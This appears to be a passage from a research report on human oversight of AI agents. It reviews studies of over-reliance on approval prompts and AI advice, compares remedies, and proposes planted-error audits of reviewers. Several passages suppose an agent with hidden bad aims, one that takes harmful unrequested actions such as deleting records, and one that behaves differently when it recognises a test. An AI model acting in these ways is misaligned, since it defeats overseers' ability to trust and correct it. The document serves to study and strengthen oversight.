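Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the harmful output, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The other 910 accepted it, which is over-reliance by definition, however rare dangerous commands are in ordinary work. An approval rate alone doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody knows how many of the approved requests should have been refused.

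The catch rate alone doesn't show how often people approve dangerous commands in practice, because that also depends on how often agents propose them. If 1 request in 10,000 were dangerous and a programmer saw 100 requests a day, then at this catch rate they would approve a dangerous one about every 116 working days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage. If a reliable check took ten seconds, checking every request would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command did damage equivalent to more than about 28 hours of work.

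The testers also had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage their own projects. People at work might catch more. Still, real harm does get past manual approval. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These were only flagged sessions, so the figure doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use.

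#### The fall after fifty prompts

Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the complacency found in laboratory studies of automation. Some of the decline may be due to differences between people, since someone who approves quickly from the start will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The fall could reflect a lower acceptance threshold, poorer discrimination or both. We would need to know how often testers refused safe commands at each stage to tell which. If they refused 3 per cent of safe commands early on, the rate at which users refuse prompts in general, their d-prime would have been about 0.93. If they still refused 3 per cent after 50 prompts, it would have dropped to 0.24, and they would hardly have been distinguishing safe commands from unsafe ones. But if they refused only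 0.5 per cent by then, their d-prime would be unchanged and they would only have become more lenient.

#### Everyday requests in plain language

People did much better in an experiment with shorter sessions and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty-four participants decided on every action separately, and they blocked 59.6 per cent of these 7 and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required. These rates correspond to a d-prime of about 1.8, roughly twice the hypothetical figure for the testers early in a session.

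The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Yan described each action in ordinary words, participants made only 18 decisions, and nearly two in five actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. "Unwanted" is also a milder standard than "dangerous". Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Participants weren't approving everything by reflex, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision.

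### Doctors who review AI advice

Professionals also accept planted errors in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

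*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors whose AI recommendations were all sound scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got flawed recommendations on half of the cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since both groups had sound advice on the other half of the cases, the loss on the flawed cases alone may have been about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70 per cent in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

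This trial is well controlled, but the difference between the groups reflects more than over-reliance, because on the flawed cases one group got wrong advice while the other got right advice. A doctor who ignored the wrong advice might still have scored lower than a colleague who had good help. A third group working without AI would have shown how much harm the errors did by themselves.

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues measured acceptance more directly. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

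Expertise reduces overreliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for classifying mammograms that appeared to come from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The initial run of correct suggestions may have contributed to these falls, but every radiologist saw it, so the experiment can't show how much.

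Records from a working hospital system seem to suggest the opposite. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York who could use AI drafts when answering patients. They used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. This doesn't prove under-reliance, for the same reason that 97 per cent approval doesn't prove over-reliance. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that never received a reply, and nobody had established which drafts were good.

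### Fatigue, habit or trust

None of these studies measured how warm or competent people thought the AI was, so they can't show whether either judgement caused the approvals. There are at least three other possible explanations: checking gets more tiring, clicking "approve" becomes automatic with repetition, or people trust the agent and no longer expect to find anything wrong. All of these are commonly called "approval fatigue", but the data don't show that fatigue is the cause.

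People's own accounts support all three. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and 57 per cent said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. One interviewee saw the same kind of request so often that they "stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

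Interviewees' trust could also be narrow. One programmer trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". This is closer to a doubt about the tool's honesty than about its skill.

Self-reports are limited here because people don't notice what they overlook. Seventy per cent of the respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. They may be right, or they may be as likely as Anthropic's testers to approve a dangerous command.

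Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because the case for its automatic alternative is stronger if manual approval works badly. It published the approval rates and the tester study in the announcement that made that alternative the default, and it chose the commands, the setting and the figures to publish. The medical studies also found substantial over-reliance, which makes the general finding more credible, but they don't confirm the 13.6 per cent, and Yan's participants did far better under different conditions.

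#### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by first having everyone supervise the same agent through 50 routine requests. They would then randomly assign people to carry on as before, take a break, switch to an unfamiliar agent, or see the same agent's requests in a new layout. Everyone would then see a dangerous request.

| Change before the dangerous request | If fatigue is the cause | If habit is the cause | If trust is the cause |
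| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rest break | Detection recovers | Little change | Little change |
| An unfamiliar agent, same layout | Little change | Little change | Detection recovers |
| The same agent, new layout | Little change | Detection recovers | Little change |

Real results would be less clear, since a break can also disrupt a habit and a new agent may make people more alert for a while. Recording how often people refuse harmless requests would show whether a change made them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only made them stricter.

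The same experiment could test the effects of warmth and competence. Half the participants would receive friendly messages, and the other half would receive terse ones with identical content. Separately, the researchers would vary how many errors the agent made in the routine requests, and whether it had passed up a saving that its owner wouldn't have wanted. Participants would rate the agent's friendliness, intentions and ability before the dangerous request, so that their response to that request couldn't affect the ratings.

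Such an experiment would have to be large. If 5 per cent of people catch the dangerous request after a long session, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent. An effect of warmth could be harder to detect. If a friendly manner raised the odds of approval by a third, which would be consistent with the advice experiments, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would fall to about 10.6 per cent. To detect that, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group, or more than three times as many as Anthropic tested.

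## Tested ways to bring reliance into line with performance

Overseers let through many of the errors that researchers plant in AI output. A remedy can make overseers stricter about all output, which adds under-reliance, or help them tell correct output from errors. Raees and Papangelis note that several remedies in the experiments they reviewed reduced appropriate reliance or at best left it unchanged.

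### Displayed confidence

An AI system can show a confidence score beside each output to help the overseer judge its competence case by case, which a general reputation for accuracy can't do. The score doesn't reveal the system's intentions. The storage agent could be 99 per cent sure, and right, that deleting a set of records would lower the bill, even if the overseer wanted to keep them.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The label was accurate on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

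| Result | Label was a good guide | Label was misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Index of giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of rejecting right advice after a wrong answer | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Each index compares the harmful reaction with the sensible one, so a value above 1 means the harmful reaction was more common. Low confidence in a right answer was especially harmful, because most people who could have corrected a mistake didn't.

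The 20-point gap doesn't measure what an organisation would gain by adding confidence labels to its AI, because every participant saw both kinds of label from the same AI and nobody saw advice without a label. The puzzles also came in the same order with the same labels for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

People followed the labels even though, on the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the labels were misleading almost as often as they were helpful. Participants rated confident advice as clearly more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), but Fregosi and colleagues found only a small difference between good and misleading labels (2.21 against 2.09).

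#### Scores that are too high or too low

People seldom notice when an AI is overconfident or underconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify American cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people got no information about the AI's accuracy. In the second, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs.

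The table uses the researchers' misuse and disuse rates, which track over-reliance and under-reliance.

| The AI's confidence | Noticed the problem | Misuse | Disuse | Rise in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | – | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| Too high | 26% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| Too high, with warning and feedback | 74% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |
| Too low | 29% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
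| Too low, with warning and feedback | 76% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |

The warning about overconfidence reduced misuse but increased disuse, so accuracy hardly improved. Participants' average trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although its accuracy hadn't changed. They could have subtracted ten points from each confidence score and otherwise relied on the AI as before. The warning's wording may partly explain the drop, because it gave the example of an AI that claims 90 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

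It isn't surprising that so few people noticed the problem by themselves. It takes the outcomes of about 140 cases to tell reliably that an AI claiming 80 per cent accuracy is right only 70 per cent of the time. A developer can check that many cases before release, but an overseer who sees ten photographs and gets no feedback can't.

#### What a good score is worth

Accurate scores show overseers where to spend their effort. Suppose the storage agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. If 15 of the wrong requests are among those 100, a reviewer who checks only the doubtful ones can catch three-quarters of the errors with a tenth of the work. If the marks were random, the reviewer would catch two errors on average.

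Language models haven't always provided scores this useful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent however good or bad their explanations were. Scores that stay this high regardless of quality don't help a reviewer decide which outputs to check first. Current models may do better, and an organisation can check by comparing its own system's scores with known outcomes.

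Even if confidence scores are accurate, so that 80 per cent of the outputs with a score of 80 are right, they don't help people find the 20 per cent that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which, for this reason, confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether people calibrate their reliance better when a display shows which parts of an answer are doubtful. The study used 192 participants and eight difficult medical questions, four of which the AI answered wrongly. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw a heat map of individual words. A control group saw no scores.

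Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays that showed an AI's uncertainty at different levels of detail. None of them reliably improved accuracy. The heat map made people agree with the AI more, and the scores for reasoning steps made them check outside sources less. The heat map showed how likely the model was to choose each word, not whether the claim was true, so it may have reassured people about fluent mistakes. Each display also used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

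In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, extra detail also did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. Across all versions of the display, they rejected about 28 per cent of the right advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, which corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.3. They made the appropriate choice in 62 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the display, compared with the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

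### Worded doubt

A language model can also express doubt in its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time, and a fourth had no AI. For two of the groups with AI, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt. One group saw it in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other saw an impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...").

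| Result | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (out of 5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, it significantly reduced people's agreement with its answers and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt had weaker, nonsignificant effects. The main drawback was that people were less willing to use an AI that repeatedly said it wasn't sure. Their belief in its trustworthiness (its ability, benevolence and integrity) barely changed. The doubt seems to have affected how people used the answers more than what they thought of the AI.

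The researchers attached expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt contained no information about which answers were wrong. It's therefore odd that accuracy rose so much. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues reports results separately for right and wrong answers, and we can use their figures to estimate roughly how well participants told the two apart.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | D-prime |
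| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group that never saw doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |

Within the first-person group, people were less likely to accept an answer that expressed doubt, whether it was right or wrong, but were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stricter threshold for accepting answers would have the same effect. But even when answers expressed no doubt, this group seems to have told right from wrong answers better than the control group did. This suggests that an occasional "I'm not sure" works partly as a general reminder to check, making people more careful with all answers, though the estimates are too uncertain to settle this.

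If an accurate agent expressed doubt at random, most of the extra refusals would be of right requests. For example, if the same changes in acceptance applied to 1,000 requests from the storage agent, of which 20 are wrong, the reviewer would refuse about 29 more right requests and about 2 more wrong ones. Doubt would be much more useful if it appeared mainly on the wrong requests.

Phrases that mean nearly the same thing can also produce different levels of reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52 per cent of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". For comparison, they relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time and on "I am certain it's" 96 per cent. A model that alternates between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" would therefore change people's reliance while expressing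 almost the same confidence.

In everyday use, the doubt an AI expresses in its answers is only weakly linked to whether users check them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 AI answers from real conversations, along with the user's next message. When an answer contained something to check, users asked for support or disputed it about 29 per cent of the time. Both reactions tended to be more common when the answer expressed doubt, and the link was slightly stronger for asking for support than for disputing. These are correlations, and the records don't include searches outside the chat.

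In the same records, about 32 per cent of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a written web address that people could use to check them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites an experiment in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources don't fully solve the problem, since participants in the quiz with a warm chatbot could search the web and still accepted many of the chatbot's errors.

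### Forced reflection

People can ignore a confidence score or an expression of doubt. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people so that they have to think before they accept an output. They are meant to make people evaluate each output instead of relying on their overall impression of the system, and they don't correct a particular belief about the AI's competence or intentions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one design, people decided before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The experiment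 compared these designs with ordinary displays that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary display | Forced reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because, judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which offset most of the gain.

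Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly so. The conflict with satisfaction was clearer between individuals, as people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose a design by user ratings could therefore choose the one with the most over-reliance.

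The benefits were also uneven on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while others' improvement from 3 to 6 per cent wasn't significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice isn't enough by itself. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, and participants in both experiments on misleading confidence also answered first. It's also awkward for permission prompts, because the reviewer would have to work out independently which backups to delete, and the company uses the agent to avoid that work.

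Questions about the agent's plan may suit this kind of oversight better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

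The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions seemed to work less well than asking only about assumptions. Yet participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose remedies by how helpful people think they are.

Asking about assumptions might also expose a bad aim, which few of the other remedies could do. The storage agent's plan might assume that nobody needs files that have gone unopened for a year. A reviewer who noticed this could realize that auditors may need them. Ghosh and colleagues tested only writing tasks, so it is uncertain whether people would find such an assumption in a plan whose author had reason to hide it.

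### A more neutral manner

No trial seems to have measured how reliance changes when an assistant is given a neutral or less human-like style as a remedy, or when users can control its tone. The nearest evidence is a quiz by Yazan and colleagues that compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. Its results suggest that switching from a warm style to a neutral one would make people accept fewer wrong answers, but probably fewer right ones too, with no detectable change in checking or accuracy. If so, a neutral style could correct an overseer who is too lenient, but would do little for one who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

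A developer who makes an assistant less warm by stopping it from calling itself "I" might also weaken its warnings, because expressions of doubt had the strongest effect in the first person. People who saw first-person doubt didn't rate the AI as more human-like, so developers may be able to keep such warnings and drop the greetings and emojis.

### Stated values and outside evidence

Judgements about an AI system's intentions are the hardest to correct, because the system can so easily produce a statement about its own aims. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a statement of values presented by the experimenters. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values, such as how important religion and work are, and showed its answers as bar charts to some of their 149 American and Indian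 participants. All participants then wrote two short texts with autocomplete suggestions from the same model.

The AI's share of the final text was 24 per cent in the group that saw only the AI's values before writing and 36 per cent in the control group. Two other groups answered the survey themselves first, and one of them saw a direct comparison with the AI's answers. The reductions in these two groups were smaller and not statistically significant. Participants whose values differed more from the AI's also relied on it less.

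This is evidence that beliefs about an AI's values affect reliance, but it is weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues seem to have counted each person's two texts as separate observations, which makes the result appear more certain than it is. The task also had no right or wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether reliance became better calibrated. Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so people may just have become more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

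Other research has focused on trust. In 2021, Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues studied whether people trust an agent more when its values resemble their own, and in 2024 they published work on explanations that show an agent's integrity. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), they called for better ways to model an AI's integrity and benevolence, and concluded that researchers still lacked an adequate way to measure appropriate trust.

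An AI's general statements about its values probably can't help overseers tell which outputs to rely on. "I put your interests first" applies equally to every request, so it can only make the overseer more or less lenient overall. Such a statement strongly raised trust in the money game, but an agent with bad aims could say the same.

A specific statement of limits can be more useful. If the storage agent reports that it has no access to the audit calendar, the reviewer knows to check requests that involve financial records. The agent's honesty matters less here because it has little to gain by inventing a weakness. However, it might leave out the limits that matter most.

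Evidence from outside the conversation is harder for an agent to influence through its wording. An auditor could give the storage agent 300 opportunities to save money by deleting something the company wants to keep. If it takes none of them, the true rate of such deletions in similar situations is probably below 1 per cent. If it takes several, all involving files with no recent activity, the reviewer knows which requests to examine. These results would improve the reviewer's discrimination between good and bad requests, as well as help set a suitable threshold.

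Audits are useful only if the agent behaves the same way at work, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Incident records don't have this weakness because they come from real work, but they contain only the problems that somebody noticed and reported. They also tend to leave out how often the agent faced a similar choice and acted well. Ten incidents would be alarming if the agent had faced a hundred such choices, but might not be if it had faced a million. An organisation needs both kinds of evidence, though no experiment described here has tested whether giving overseers this evidence improves their decisions.

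### Planted errors and two error rates

An organisation can test its own oversight by planting harmful requests that look genuine but that the system won't carry out even if a reviewer approves them. Anthropic used this method in a study of paid testers, and most of them accepted a dangerous command. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

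The catch rate isn't enough, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. A company also needs to know what share of sound requests reviewers wrongly refuse. It can have an expert re-examine a sample of refused requests to estimate how many were sound, then compare that number with all the sound requests that reviewers saw.

The two rates together suggest which remedy to try:

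| Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Likely problem | Remedy to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many | Few | Threshold too lenient | Forced reflection, or a more neutral manner |
| Few | Many | Threshold too strict | Evidence of the agent's record, or fewer prompts for actions that are easy to undo |
| Many | Many | Poor discrimination | Accurate confidence scores, sources, or fuller descriptions of each request |

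What counts as "many" or "few" depends on the stakes and on how often real requests are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of the planted errors and refuse 4 per cent of sound requests. If 2 per cent of real requests are wrong, they will approve about 8 wrong requests in every 1,000 and refuse about 39 sound ones. That is a good result if approving a wrong request is a hundred times as bad as refusing a sound one, but a wasteful one if the two mistakes are equally bad.

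A team can produce enough results for this method. If 20 reviewers together handle 1,000 requests a day and one request in 100 is a planted error, the company will have 200 results in 20 working days, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. Each reviewer will have seen only about ten planted errors, far too few to judge them individually, so the method is better for comparing designs than for ranking staff.

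The planted errors should include both honest mistakes and bad aims. In one, the storage agent might confuse two folders with similar names. In another, it might correctly identify an old archive that the company is legally required to keep, and propose deleting it anyway. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the confused folders but only 10 per cent of the archives, they are checking the agent's competence and taking its aims for granted, which a confidence score wouldn't fix.

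Catch rates measured with planted errors are probably higher than catch rates for real errors. Reviewers who know about the programme may pay more attention, and frequent planted errors make harmful requests seem more common than they are. A company also can't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of. These problems affect comparisons between designs less than they affect the rates themselves, as long as reviewers see the same mix of planted errors under each design.

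A company could also compare friendly and terse requests in this way, which would provide the missing trial of how manner affects reliance. Smaller companies could pool their results to get enough reviewers.
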